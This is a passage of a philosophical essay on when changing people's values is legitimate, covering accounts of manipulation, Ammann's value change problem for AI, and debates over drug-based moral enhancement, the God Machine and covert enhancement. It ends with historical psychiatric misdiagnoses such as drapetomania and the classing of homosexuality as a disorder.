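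Frankfurt's account of freedom suggests judging influence by whether it brings someone's desires closer to the ones they want to have. Helping a woman stop envying her sister passes this test if she wants to stop. A dealer who strengthens a reluctant addict's craving fails it, even if he does so openly.

The weakness is that someone who can change a person's desire may also be able to change the person's desires about that desire. Alfred Mele gave the best-known example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests and gets less done. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he hires brainwashers, who study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values, erasing any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her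 devotion to philosophy, she approves of it wholeheartedly.

Beth's desires are as coherent as Ann's. If coherence were all that mattered, Beth would have no more reason to complain than Ann. Mele concluded that whether a person's values are their own depends partly on how the person acquired them.

Frankfurt held that if people identify with what moves them, how they came to do so makes no difference to their freedom or responsibility. He may be right about responsibility, since we might well blame the new Beth if she wrote a cruel review. But that doesn't excuse the dean. He took away the other things in Beth's life without asking her, so she has a complaint even if she no longer feels like making it.

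But values can't count as manipulated just because they have causes the person didn't choose, since everybody's values do. According to Mele, the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she could not readily shed. This distinguishes her from Ann but is less useful for children. An eight-year-old has only begun to develop that capacity, so there is less of it to bypass, and a teacher could instil a good deal without violating Mele's condition. Presumably, the teacher must avoid leaving the pupil unable to reconsider those lessons at eighteen.

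### Self-determination

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways for people's values to change. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, she argues that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. Builders of such systems therefore have to avoid causing illegitimate changes without preventing legitimate ones, which Ammann calls the value change problem.

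Ammann explains the distinction with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert with a jazz-loving friend but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening carefully, struggles at first, and ends up loving the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the difference must lie in the process. She proposes that it lies in how far each person determined the process and could slow it down, stop it or change its direction. Daniel could have given up at any time.

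Ammann's account of Daniel draws on Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018). For Callard, an aspirant is someone working towards a value they don't yet hold. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who can't yet hear what is good about the music. The student can't cite a love of music as the reason for attending, but would miss the point by attending only for the grade. Callard says aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of something they expect to understand better later.

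This partly answers Paul. The vampire's bite happens once and can't be undone, so the human has to judge everything in advance. Daniel makes many small decisions and understands a little more each time. Before he buys a second concert ticket, he needs to know only whether the first concert gave him reason to go on, not what it is like to love jazz. The couple also fell in love step by step, but neither of them had planned the steps. When a designer has planned them, the user needs to know roughly where they lead.

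But aspiration covers only some legitimate changes. The meat-eater, for example, had no inkling that animals mattered until the friend brought it up. A designer can also supply the inkling that aspiration starts from. If the cult had handed out leaflets hinting at the depths of jazz, Elsa might have arrived already eager to appreciate it.

Ammann admits that some cases are unclear. For example, Finley has no particular interest in jazz until a recommendation system starts showing videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app. But Finley never set out to change, and the company cared more about viewing time than about broadening anyone's taste.

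One of several objections readers raised to Ammann's argument is that people constantly absorb the values of new social groups. They begin by pretending to hold those values, find the pretence hard to keep up, and eventually hold them sincerely. Hardly anyone chooses this or notices it in time to stop, yet it is usually harmless. If Ammann's test ruled out all such change, it would be too strict. She can reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that colleagues who make someone keener on punctuality haven't exploited them as the cult exploited Elsa.

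The same reader gave a harder case. Someone is offered a million dollars for each pill they take that makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. They choose every dose and could stop at any point, but each pill makes them a little more willing to take the next. So the freedom to change course protects people only while they still have values that would lead them to use it. The reader suggests that they could sign an agreement limiting what their later self may do, but that self may object to being bound by scruples it no longer shares.

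Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might have excellent reasons to cross, even though they can't safely reconsider partway. Ammann saw the strength of this argument, but was wary of relying on what a wiser version of the person would accept, since nobody knows what that version would accept or whether there is only one. She accepted that her standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out.

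A third reader held that our basic values are fixed, or should be, and that only our opinions about how to serve them should develop. On this view, Daniel discovered that jazz served something he had cared about all along. But it is hard to say what that was, unless it was something as general as enjoyment, in which case almost any change of taste, including Elsa's, could count as the same kind of discovery.

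Ammann also claims that preventing legitimate change can wrong people. A society that arbitrarily stopped its members from taking up new pursuits would restrict their freedom even if it left their present values intact. Software could do this unintentionally. Ammann adapts an argument by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen about turning values into numbers. School grades direct attention to whatever they measure, and students who attend only to grades may stop noticing curiosity and so never find out what the grades leave out. Similarly, someone reading job applications may realise halfway through the pile that the firm needs a quality it had forgotten to list, whereas a program that ranks applicants by fixed criteria will pass over it. An assistant that recommended evenings out based on Daniel's existing tastes would never have sent him to a jazz concert.

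The extreme case is lock-in, where someone's values become fixed and later, legitimate changes of mind are impossible. The possibility of legitimate change complicates the idea that a company should correct for its product's influence by returning users to their starting points. If the company reversed every change, Daniel would go back to falling asleep in the concert hall. It would have to reverse only the changes its product caused and keep those that people made for themselves, and the two will often be hard to separate.

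### What makes an influence manipulative

Ammann objects to the cult partly because its methods are manipulative, so her test depends on an account of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence: the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. People who know that someone is trying to influence them can take this into account like any other fact. The three imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them, not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are doing and resist. If other friends secretly arrange for the person to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, that is manipulation, even though it leads to a better decision.

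In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation can be completely open. In one example, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes there. She feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. In another, a woman approaching thirty who works in online marketing starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

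Susser and his colleagues would say that people in such cases either could have resisted and were moved by bad reasons, or could not have resisted and were coerced. Neither description quite fits the marketing expert, because nobody has threatened her and she doesn't think an advertisement is any reason to have a child.

Klenk also argues, without relying on intuitions about examples, that whether someone acted manipulatively should depend on what that person did. Under a definition that requires manipulation to be successfully hidden, a salesman who plays on a customer's pride to sell a more expensive car hasn't acted manipulatively if the customer sees through it. That definition also encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks when they could be stopping the people who use them.

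Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person might have for doing so. Klenk doesn't think this is always wrong, and expects that parents of small children may often do it permissibly. His account also fits much of software design. A company that tries many versions of an app and keeps whichever one makes users most forgiving doesn't care whether it has given them a reason to forgive. The influence would be just as careless if the company published this policy.

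In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives his simplest definition of manipulation as trickery that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He concedes that no single definition covers every case. For example, telling a friend that you will be devastated if they miss your birthday party may be manipulative without tricking anyone. Replacing "trickery" with "influence" would cover such cases, but it would also cover mere condescension, which is disrespectful without necessarily being manipulative.

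Sunstein gave another example in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). He said that he had worked on his book for fifteen years and that, with two children and two dogs, he didn't know how he would cope if people disliked it. He then called this an act of manipulation and defined manipulation as a form of trickery. The joke works because everyone can see what he is doing, which makes it an odd example of a trick.

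People can also legitimately come to care about something without reflecting on it. Sunstein describes a girl who cries because her mother is going to miss her school play. Sincere tears give the mother information she ought to take into account, but if the girl is faking them, she is manipulating her mother. He adds that people who fall in love seldom deliberate about it, and perhaps shouldn't. Klenk makes a similar objection to an earlier version of Sunstein's definition. The objection matters a good deal for values, because people mostly come to love music, places and each other without reasoning their way to it. Even Daniel can't have argued himself into enjoying a saxophone solo, though he could ask throughout whether he wanted to go on.

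A person can also be manipulated while reflecting. *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (Baron, 2016) argues that Sunstein should distinguish good reflection, which is actively open-minded, from bad. A chatbot could keep someone thinking hard for an hour while mentioning only the considerations on one side. The persuading chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment did something close to this, since it offered real considerations but hid which way it was pushing. The biased autocomplete had the opposite problem, because it influenced even people who knew about the bias. Neither openness nor engaging a person's judgment guarantees the other, so a designer who wants to avoid manipulation has to check both.

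Avoiding manipulation is not quite the same as being legitimate. Sunstein allows that someone might be justified in manipulating a spouse to reduce a serious risk to the spouse's health, in which case the spouse might have no justified complaint. Such cases are a weak precedent for designers, who seldom know a user as well as spouses know each other and can't easily be held to account.

### The tests applied to four cases

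The table below compares the verdicts on the pupil, the tablet, the woman's envy and the companion app. These verdicts apply if the patient asked for the tablet and the assistant openly suggests exercises to the woman. If the assistant instead secretly filtered news of her sister's promotions, it would be hiding its influence and taking control of the process from her.

Later endorsement is the worst test because it is most lenient towards the maker of the companion app, who has the weakest defence. Prior consent would rule out most of what teachers do. Self-determination gives more plausible answers in all four cases, provided that people keep both the desire and the ability to change course. But none of these tests covers whether someone has the standing to influence another person's values, so the stranger at the playground fence would get the same result as the teacher.

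| Test | Teaching a pupil honesty | Tablet for anger | Help with envy | App that makes users forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Fails: the pupil has not asked | Passes, though he can't fully foresee the result | Passes | Fails |
| Later endorsement | Probably passes, but the lessons help to produce the approval | Probably passes, but his calm may colour his answer | May fail if she misses her ambition | Probably passes: forgiving users forgive the maker |
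| Fit with higher-order desires | Unclear: an eight-year-old has few settled ones | Passes if he wants to be less angry | Passes | Passes only for users who wanted to be more forgiving |
| Self-determination | Partly passes: the pupil can question the lessons but can't leave | Passes if he can stop taking it and would still want to if it went badly | Passes | Fails: users can't redirect a change they don't know about |
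| Absence of manipulation | Passes if the teacher is open and gives reasons | Passes as open influence, but the drug itself bypasses reflection | Passes | Fails: the maker hides the influence and gives users no reasons |
| Main disagreement | Consent against endorsement | Hidden influence against bypassed reflection | Later regret against everything else | Later endorsement against nearly everything else |

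## May people be made morally better by technical means?

Philosophers have argued since 2008 about using technology to make people morally better, mostly discussing drugs that do not yet exist. A man who asks his doctor for a pill to control his anger knows what it is for and can stop taking it, but the pill gives him no reason to be gentle. Some philosophers therefore think it is a poor way to become a better person, or no way at all. Others reply that nuclear weapons and engineered viruses make the world too dangerous to reject such methods on those grounds.

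### Weakening bad emotions

The philosopher Thomas Douglas began with a modest claim in *Moral Enhancement* (2008), which answered people who oppose all biomedical enhancement of the healthy, often because it would harm others. Someone who takes a drug to become cleverer, for example, may beat a rival to a job. That objection hardly applies to better motives, since other people usually benefit from them. On Douglas's definition, people morally enhance themselves if they make a change that they can reasonably expect to leave them with better motives overall than they would otherwise have had. He doesn't claim that they will have a better character or even behave better.

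People disagree about which motives are good, since some prize sympathy and others correct reasoning. Douglas avoids taking sides by looking for emotions that interfere with both. One is a strong aversion to certain racial groups, which can bias someone trying to weigh two people's claims fairly and stop them sympathising with one of the two. Another is the impulse to violent aggression. A bystander may need it when someone attacks a stranger in the street, but after a mild insult it only impairs thinking. He argues that weakening such "counter-moral emotions" would sometimes improve a person's motives, whichever plausible moral theory is true.

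Douglas then imagines Smith, who will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill that weakens the emotion behind them. The pill has no side effects, and Smith chooses to take it freely and for the best possible reasons. Michael Sandel has objected that enhancement shows an unwillingness to accept what we have been given, but Smith surely ought not to accept bad motives. Others would call the pill unnatural. Douglas answers that it isn't supernatural, that being unusual doesn't make it wrong, and that moral education is also unnatural if the word just means artificial. Someone might also object that the pill limits Smith's freedom from within. Douglas replies that a violent impulse already limits his freedom, and that the pill weakens the impulse.

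A less familiar worry is that good people invite others to exploit them. Douglas describes two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catch. Neither can see how much the other takes, but Jim knows Jack's motives and cares only about his own payoff. If Jack is going to overfish, Jim gets 5 by keeping the agreement and 1 by breaking it, so he keeps it. If a pill makes Jack honest, Jim gets 10 by keeping the agreement and 11 by breaking it, so he breaks it. But a small change in the payoffs reverses this. Sam, another fisherman, gets 1 by keeping the agreement with a dishonest partner and 5 by breaking it, so he breaks it. With an honest partner, he gets 10 by keeping it and 9 by breaking it, so he keeps it. One person's honesty can therefore make another behave worse or better, and Douglas sees no reason to expect more cheating overall.

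Douglas's case is persuasive partly because he assumed away so many difficulties, including the imprecision of drugs. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, doubted that any real drug could be precise enough. He argued that an aversion to a racial group, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. He credited education, public disapproval and law with a dramatic reduction in racism over the previous century. He also feared that a drug which weakened bad aversions would weaken good ones, such as our aversion to someone who has tortured a person we love. Douglas can accept all this, since he claimed only that weakening an emotion would sometimes help. Harris said he would welcome a drug that affected only the right targets, so the two disagree mainly about whether anyone will ever make one.

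### The argument from catastrophe

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 paper that if safe and effective moral enhancement ever becomes available, there will be strong reasons to make it compulsory, not merely to permit it.

Their first premise is that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Harris called this absurd. He pointed to Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who in December 2009 threw himself at a man trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that hardly anyone ever gets such a chance, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day. They added that a killer takes away all the good in the victim's future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the countless conditions that future depends on. They compared a life to a house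 of cards, which falls if someone removes one card but stands only while nearly all of them stay in place. They seem to be right. The extreme case is an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which they call Ultimate Harm. Nobody could do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will last for ever.

The second premise is that scientific progress gives more and more people the means of mass killing, and will do so faster if people use drugs or other technology to become cleverer. The third is that in a population as large as ours, a few people are bound to want to use those means unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced. Harris objected that careless and incompetent people are dangerous too. Persson and Savulescu agreed, and said they had called moral enhancement necessary for safety, not sufficient.

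Their fourth premise is that nobody can enhance people on the required scale now or will be able to soon. They conclude that, until someone can, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse. They don't want research to stop, because finding a method of enhancement depends on it.

One argument for making moral enhancement compulsory is that the people who most need it would be unlikely to volunteer. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (Sparrow, 2014) points out that people who hate their government are among the least likely to accept its offer of moral improvement. Climate change, which Persson and Savulescu also hope to address, raises a different difficulty, because a voluntary programme would need the public spirit it is meant to create. If few others take the drug, one more person taking it achieves almost nothing, and if many do, that person can enjoy the benefits without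 taking it.

Persson and Savulescu's argument is weakest where it moves from the danger to the remedy. If one person can destroy the world, making most people kinder isn't enough. The drug would have to work on almost everyone, including the most malicious, and Sparrow notes that people would probably respond to it to different degrees. Persson and Savulescu can reply that fewer would-be mass murderers would still mean less risk. That is true, but moral enhancement must then be compared with other ways of reducing risk, such as guarding plutonium and smallpox stocks, and it is no longer obviously necessary.

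In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow also asks who would run the programme. If people are not good enough to be trusted with the technology they already have, there is little reason to trust them with a drug that changes character, especially since it is probably easier to make citizens docile than good. A country would first need strong democratic institutions and a public able to resist demagogues, but a country with those might be able to deal with terrorism and climate change without the drug.

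Persson and Savulescu have since softened their position. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* describes their later work as a move away from universal compulsion. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) accuses them of retreating without noticing, because they once wanted to ensure that nobody would commit an atrocity and now talk of improving people's motivation.

### The God Machine

In 2012 Savulescu and Persson published a thought experiment in which atrocities are impossible. A computer called the God Machine monitors every human mind and can alter any thought within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide on something like murder, torture or rape, and makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It doesn't interfere with petty theft. Persson and Savulescu (2016) explain in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that they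 don't count this as moral enhancement, because the machine doesn't improve anyone's motives. They doubt that anyone will ever build it. They use it to ask whether there is a rational basis for the horror most people feel at the idea.

Harris had already explained his reason for such horror by quoting Milton's God, who says he made human beings "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". A person can know what is good and still choose not to do it, and Harris thinks freedom lies in having that choice. He argues that people who can't choose to do wrong deserve no credit for doing right.

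Persson and Savulescu answer with the example of someone in a locked room who enjoys the company and decides to stay, unaware that the door won't open. They argue that this person stays freely, since the lock had no part in the decision. In the same way, people who would never consider murder refrain from it for the same reasons as before. The machine does nothing to them, so they deserve as much credit as they did without it.

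Harris replies with examples of losses that nobody notices. In one, a government secretly cancels your passport, but you never try to travel. In another, seriously ill people keep painkillers in case they want to end their lives, and someone swaps the pills for sugar. In a third, the God Machine dislikes Italian and erases Harris's own shaky command of it while he sleeps. He thinks all these people have lost something, even if they never find out. He also cites John Locke's example of a man in a locked room, who Locke held stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave.

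Locke's distinction suggests that both sides are partly right. A person can deserve credit for refraining from murder and still have lost the option of committing it. How much that loss matters depends on what the option was worth. Harris's examples are effective because travel, a way out of unbearable illness and knowing Italian are all worth having. The ability to torture a child is not worth having, or is at least worth far less than the child's safety. Pugh (2017) likewise argues in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that defenders of the freedom to fall still have to explain why it should outweigh the value of people acting morally.

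In Persson and Savulescu's God Machine thought experiment, the machine takes away a would-be murderer's desire to kill as well as his ability to do it. It gives him no reason to change his mind, though he may well believe he did so himself. Persson and Savulescu concede that this interference is bad in itself and that it goes further than the law, which people can still break, but they think saving the victims' lives justifies it. Some object that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion.

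If freedom depends on how many worthwhile things a person can do, the God Machine takes away very little of it. Sparrow thinks this is the wrong way to measure freedom. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only because his master allows it, and most of us would say he isn't free. Similarly, a machine able to erase the wish to murder could erase any other wish, so Sparrow concludes that it removes people's freedom altogether.

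That goes too far if the machine can't exceed its list. But since it alters minds without anyone noticing, nobody subject to it could tell whether it was keeping to the list. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts it blocks. However, they would permanently forbid some acts and permanently permit others, and the machine would stop members of the assembly who were about to reclassify any of these. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes, such as the election of Hitler. The arrangement would prevent a parliament from legalising torture, but it would also lock in whatever the designers had put on the permanent lists, including any mistakes. A parliament doesn't control a machine that can change its members' minds before they vote. So the machine might leave people with nearly all their choices and still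 leave them dependent on whoever designed it.

### Compulsory and secret

The philosopher Parker Crutchfield argues in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* that if moral enhancement is compulsory, it would be better not to tell people about it. He assumes that the enhancement is safe and effective, and that nothing else can prevent Ultimate Harm. He also treats the programme as a public health measure, like putting fluoride in the water. He imagines children receiving the enhancement along with their vaccinations. Neither they nor their parents know about it, and it doesn't appear in their health records.

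A secret programme would miss fewer people than an open one, and nobody would suffer from knowing about it. The state would not have to fine or imprison anyone for refusing, so the rich could not escape by paying fines. Crutchfield therefore ranks secrecy ahead on utility, liberty, equality and fairness, and openness ahead on transparency, solidarity and possibly trust. Since moral and political philosophers have given more attention to the first group of values, Crutchfield thinks defenders of openness must show why the second group matters more.

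Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, disputes the scoring of covert and open programmes on liberty and utility. People who don't know that someone has restricted their liberty are deluded rather than freer. Under an open programme, they can at least choose between the treatment and the punishment for refusing it. The comparison on utility depends largely on how much extra risk openness would bring. In the summer of 2021, about 3% of people in Britain refused a Covid vaccine. The government could have reached them by disguising it as a flu jab, but Austin-Eames doubts that the gain would have justified the deception, given the damage if the public had found out, as they might well have done when so many organisations had to keep the secret.

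Crutchfield could answer that 3% is a small number for Covid but not for Ultimate Harm, which a single refuser might cause. This reply is fair on Crutchfield's assumptions, but the case for secrecy depends heavily on them. If other measures could reduce the danger, deceiving a whole population to reach the last few per cent would be much harder to defend. Austin-Eames is undecided about which kind of programme is better and asks for research on how people would react to a compulsory one.

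Crutchfield also argues that people would more easily accept their new values as their own if they didn't know where the values came from. But Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, accepted hers too, and that didn't excuse her dean. The flatmate who stirs a tablet into someone's coffee could also say that his victim isn't upset, spent no time arguing and feels like himself, but that wouldn't excuse him either.

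Crutchfield recognises that anyone who accepts that compulsory enhancement ought to be secret, but can't accept secret enhancement, has a reason to reject compulsion. Crutchfield leaves the choice to readers in this paper, but later defends giving everyone such a substance without their knowledge in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021).

Some philosophers would limit compulsion to people who are already dangerous. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* describes an argument for forcing treatment on psychopaths, on the grounds that they do great harm and that the state already punishes those who offend. At least a convicted offender would know about the treatment and could appeal to a court.

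### Is it worse to change the brain directly?

Suppose that a year of teaching and a single injection would produce the same change in a pupil's brain. Sparrow holds that the injection would still reduce the pupil's freedom in a way the teaching would not. Following the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he argues that education proceeds mostly through language. Teachers must be ready to justify what they teach, and a pupil's argument may change the teacher's mind. Someone who gives an injection treats the pupil as an object and has to consider only whether the injection worked.

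Much of upbringing doesn't fit this attractive picture of teaching. The children who wear lollipops round their necks in *Walden Two*, for example, are not taking part in a discussion. Sparrow allows for this by saying that educators must be able to give reasons if asked, even when an infant can't ask. But a doctor could also meet that standard by explaining what an injection does and answering every question about it. The important difference therefore seems to be whether the person can demand reasons and refuse if they are bad. Teachers usually allow this more than people who give injections do, but not always.

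The philosopher Neil Levy has argued for a parity principle: other things being equal, changing someone's brain is no worse than changing the surroundings they use to think. Pugh considers whether critics of moral enhancement can accept this principle. He thinks an objection based on relations between people, like Sparrow's, can avoid a serious criticism that Harris faces, but is harder to reconcile with parity. If the problem is one person's power over another, that power can be just as great when exercised through a school or a news feed.

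Sparrow's objection also doesn't apply to people who treat themselves, and he accepts that they may gain autonomy. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Sparrow remarks that Ulysses could have got the same result by drinking until he was unable to stand. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson say that enhancement would most plausibly preserve autonomy if the person chooses it autonomously and it works by weakening a desire that had been restricting their autonomy. The man who asks for the tablet because his temper keeps getting the better of him meets both conditions.

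Many people still dislike the idea. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* cites a survey about enhancing nineteen traits, in which respondents were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. They may suspect that a person who needs a pill to be kind isn't really kind. Their reluctance doesn't prove that such enhancement is wrong.

A better reason for preferring education is that a pupil can learn when honesty matters while learning that it matters, whereas a drug may simply turn a feeling up or down. Persson and Savulescu reply that by stronger sympathy they mean a greater response to good reasons for sympathy, such as another person's suffering. Sparrow says a drug would have to be very good to make us brave only in a just cause. Experiments can test whether any existing drug comes close.

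### What drugs have done so far

In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues tested citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin in the brain. Healthy volunteers took it, another drug and a placebo on separate occasions, without knowing which was which. They judged dilemmas in which the only way to save several people was to harm one. On citalopram, they were more likely to call the harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, such as killing someone by hand. They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Citalopram made people less likely to reject unfair offers, which the researchers interpreted as reluctance to harm the other player.

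Later work gives this interpretation some support. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* reports that people rejected more offers when researchers lowered their serotonin. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that most people are more averse to inflicting pain on others than on themselves. In that study, the serotonin drug again increased aversion to harm, while levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, made people less altruistic.

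But it is far from clear that citalopram made anyone morally better. A utilitarian would say that a person who now refuses to sacrifice one life to save five has become worse. Someone who accepts an unfair offer may be showing mercy or may just be less willing to defend fairness. The drug might also work more by making people cautious than by making them care about others. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes the hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant, and mentions early experiments in which rats with depleted serotonin became insensitive to punishment. In the 2015 experiment, citalopram increased people's aversion to their own pain as well as to other people's, which fits that hypothesis.

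Harris and Sarah Chan asked whether Schuringa would have tackled the bomber if a drug had made him averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that their question reads too much into the experiments, which concerned hypothetical harm to innocent people in dilemmas with no agreed solution. The other passengers held back because they were afraid, not because they thought it would be wrong to stop the bomber. This is a good defence of citalopram, but it also weakens any argument that cites the same dilemmas as evidence of moral improvement.

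Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, presents another difficulty. In five experiments published in 2011 by the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, it increased Dutch men's favouritism towards their own group overall and, to a lesser extent, their hostility to others. The men inhaled either oxytocin or a placebo through the nose, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. The tasks measured such things as how readily the men associated good words with their own group, and whether they would sacrifice one person to save several others. Men who had inhaled oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with a foreign one.

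Other experiments confirm the favouritism more clearly than the hostility. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology* of group conflict describes three earlier experiments in which De Dreu's team found that oxytocin increased trust and generosity within a group without increasing hatred of outsiders. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, a later review, reports that inhaling the hormone made Dutch participants like other Dutch people more without changing how much they liked outsiders. Favouritism can still harm outsiders. De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues (2012), in *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members*, had men play a game for real money against a rival group, and found that the hormone made them less cooperative with the rivals when weaker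 members of their own side were at risk.

Some results suggest that oxytocin does not always favour one's own group. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* mentions one experiment in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both groups when they were not competing. In *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, the body's own oxytocin was associated with giving money without favouring one's own side. The effect also seems to depend on the person, since *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) links it to how someone's testosterone responds. A government that gave oxytocin to the people of a divided city could not be confident that the two sides would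 become kinder to each other.

### One response or a better character?

Drugs, then, can change particular responses. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a 2017 review, reaches a similar conclusion about passing weak currents or magnetic pulses through the skull. According to the review, these methods will probably enhance specific capacities and affect some behaviour, but not always in the desired direction. For example, more empathy might make people kinder to their own group and harsher in retaliating against others. This is a serious problem for Persson and Savulescu, who need moral improvement to be reliable in wars, laboratories and elections, often among strangers.

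Character requires more than a reliable response. Lebkuecher, Hornewer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Moral Bioenhancement Cannot Reliably Produce Virtue*, treat virtue as a stable trait that combines the right motives, reasoning and behaviour. They accept that existing interventions can influence behaviour or dispositions, but deny that these can reliably produce virtue. Someone who cares only about conduct could reject this Aristotelian definition as one that no drug was likely to satisfy, but would still need the change to last and to apply outside the laboratory. Eberl and Ajibola (2025), in *Can We Biotechnologically Construct a Morally Better Human?*, are more favourable in principle, since enhancement might help weak-willed people act on the desires they want to have. They too list a stable, positive effect on moral disposition among the things developers would still have to achieve.

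None of this rules out Douglas's modest claim. A man whose violent temper keeps overpowering his judgment might gain a good deal from a drug that only weakened his temper, provided he chose to take it and could stop. The drug would not make him virtuous, but he might be calm enough to listen when his wife told him what his anger had been like to live with, and he would still have to decide what to do about it.

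## Should human flaws be removed?

A man who asks for a drug to calm his violent temper is fairly sure that the temper is a flaw, and his wife is certain. Designers who wanted to improve people in general would need to be as confident about many more traits, and doctors with that kind of confidence have been badly wrong before.

### Mistaken diagnoses

In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* (1851), the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed to have discovered "drapetomania", a disease that made enslaved people run away. He thought it was as much a disease of the mind as any other, and easier to cure than most. He said owners could cause it by treating slaves as equals or by being cruel to them. To prevent it, he advised owners to provide food, clothing and a fire at night, insist on submission, and whip anyone who became sulky without cause. Cartwright also described a disease,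 known to overseers as "rascality", whose victims damaged crops, broke whatever they handled and seemed not to feel punishment. Northern doctors had noticed the same behaviour and blamed slavery, an explanation he attributed to their ignorance. According to the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005), he believed that these diseases made slavery a medical necessity for the enslaved.

Cartwright was right that enslaved people ran away, and no doubt some of them did ruin crops on purpose. But he believed that God had made them to be submissive, so he saw submission as healthy and the wish to leave as a symptom. This standard also suited the owners, though it was arguably their characters that were defective.

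The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder from 1952, when it published the first edition of its diagnostic manual, until December 1973. Both the evidence and the standard used to judge it were poor. Drescher (2015) explains in *Out of DSM* that psychiatrists generalised from patients who had come to them for treatment, and other theorists relied on studies of prisoners. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients. She found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men than among the heterosexual men.

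Psychiatrists also had to decide what a disorder was. Robert Spitzer, whose proposal the association adopted, observed that other disorders regularly caused distress or made it hard to function socially, while homosexuality often did neither. Many of his colleagues still considered it less than ideal. Zachar and Kendler (2012) report in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets* that Spitzer replied that if being less than ideal were enough, racism, religious fanaticism and male chauvinism would be mental disorders too.

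Spitzer's test may help doctors decide whom to treat, but it doesn't identify flaws. A contented racist with a good job and plenty of friends has no disorder by this test, though he certainly has a flaw. Distress can also come from the way other people treat a trait. After 1973 the association kept a diagnosis for people who were unhappy about being gay and wanted to change, and it didn't drop the last version until 1987. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were also ill. *Sexual orientation and gender identity*, a later review, attributes the higher rates of distress among gay people to discrimination and their minority status. So even a sincere wish to lose a trait doesn't prove that the trait is a flaw. A gay man in 1975 who longed to be straight would have met Frankfurt's condition, since a cure would have given him the desires he wanted to have.

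It is also unsafe to rely on the professional opinion of the day. *The weight of harm* discusses a 1974 paper on treating a boy for "deviant sex-role behaviors". An editorial statement had defended the research partly because psychiatry still regarded homosexuality and unusual gender expression as pathological at the time. The reply points out that the American Psychiatric Association had removed homosexuality from its manual the year before the paper was published.

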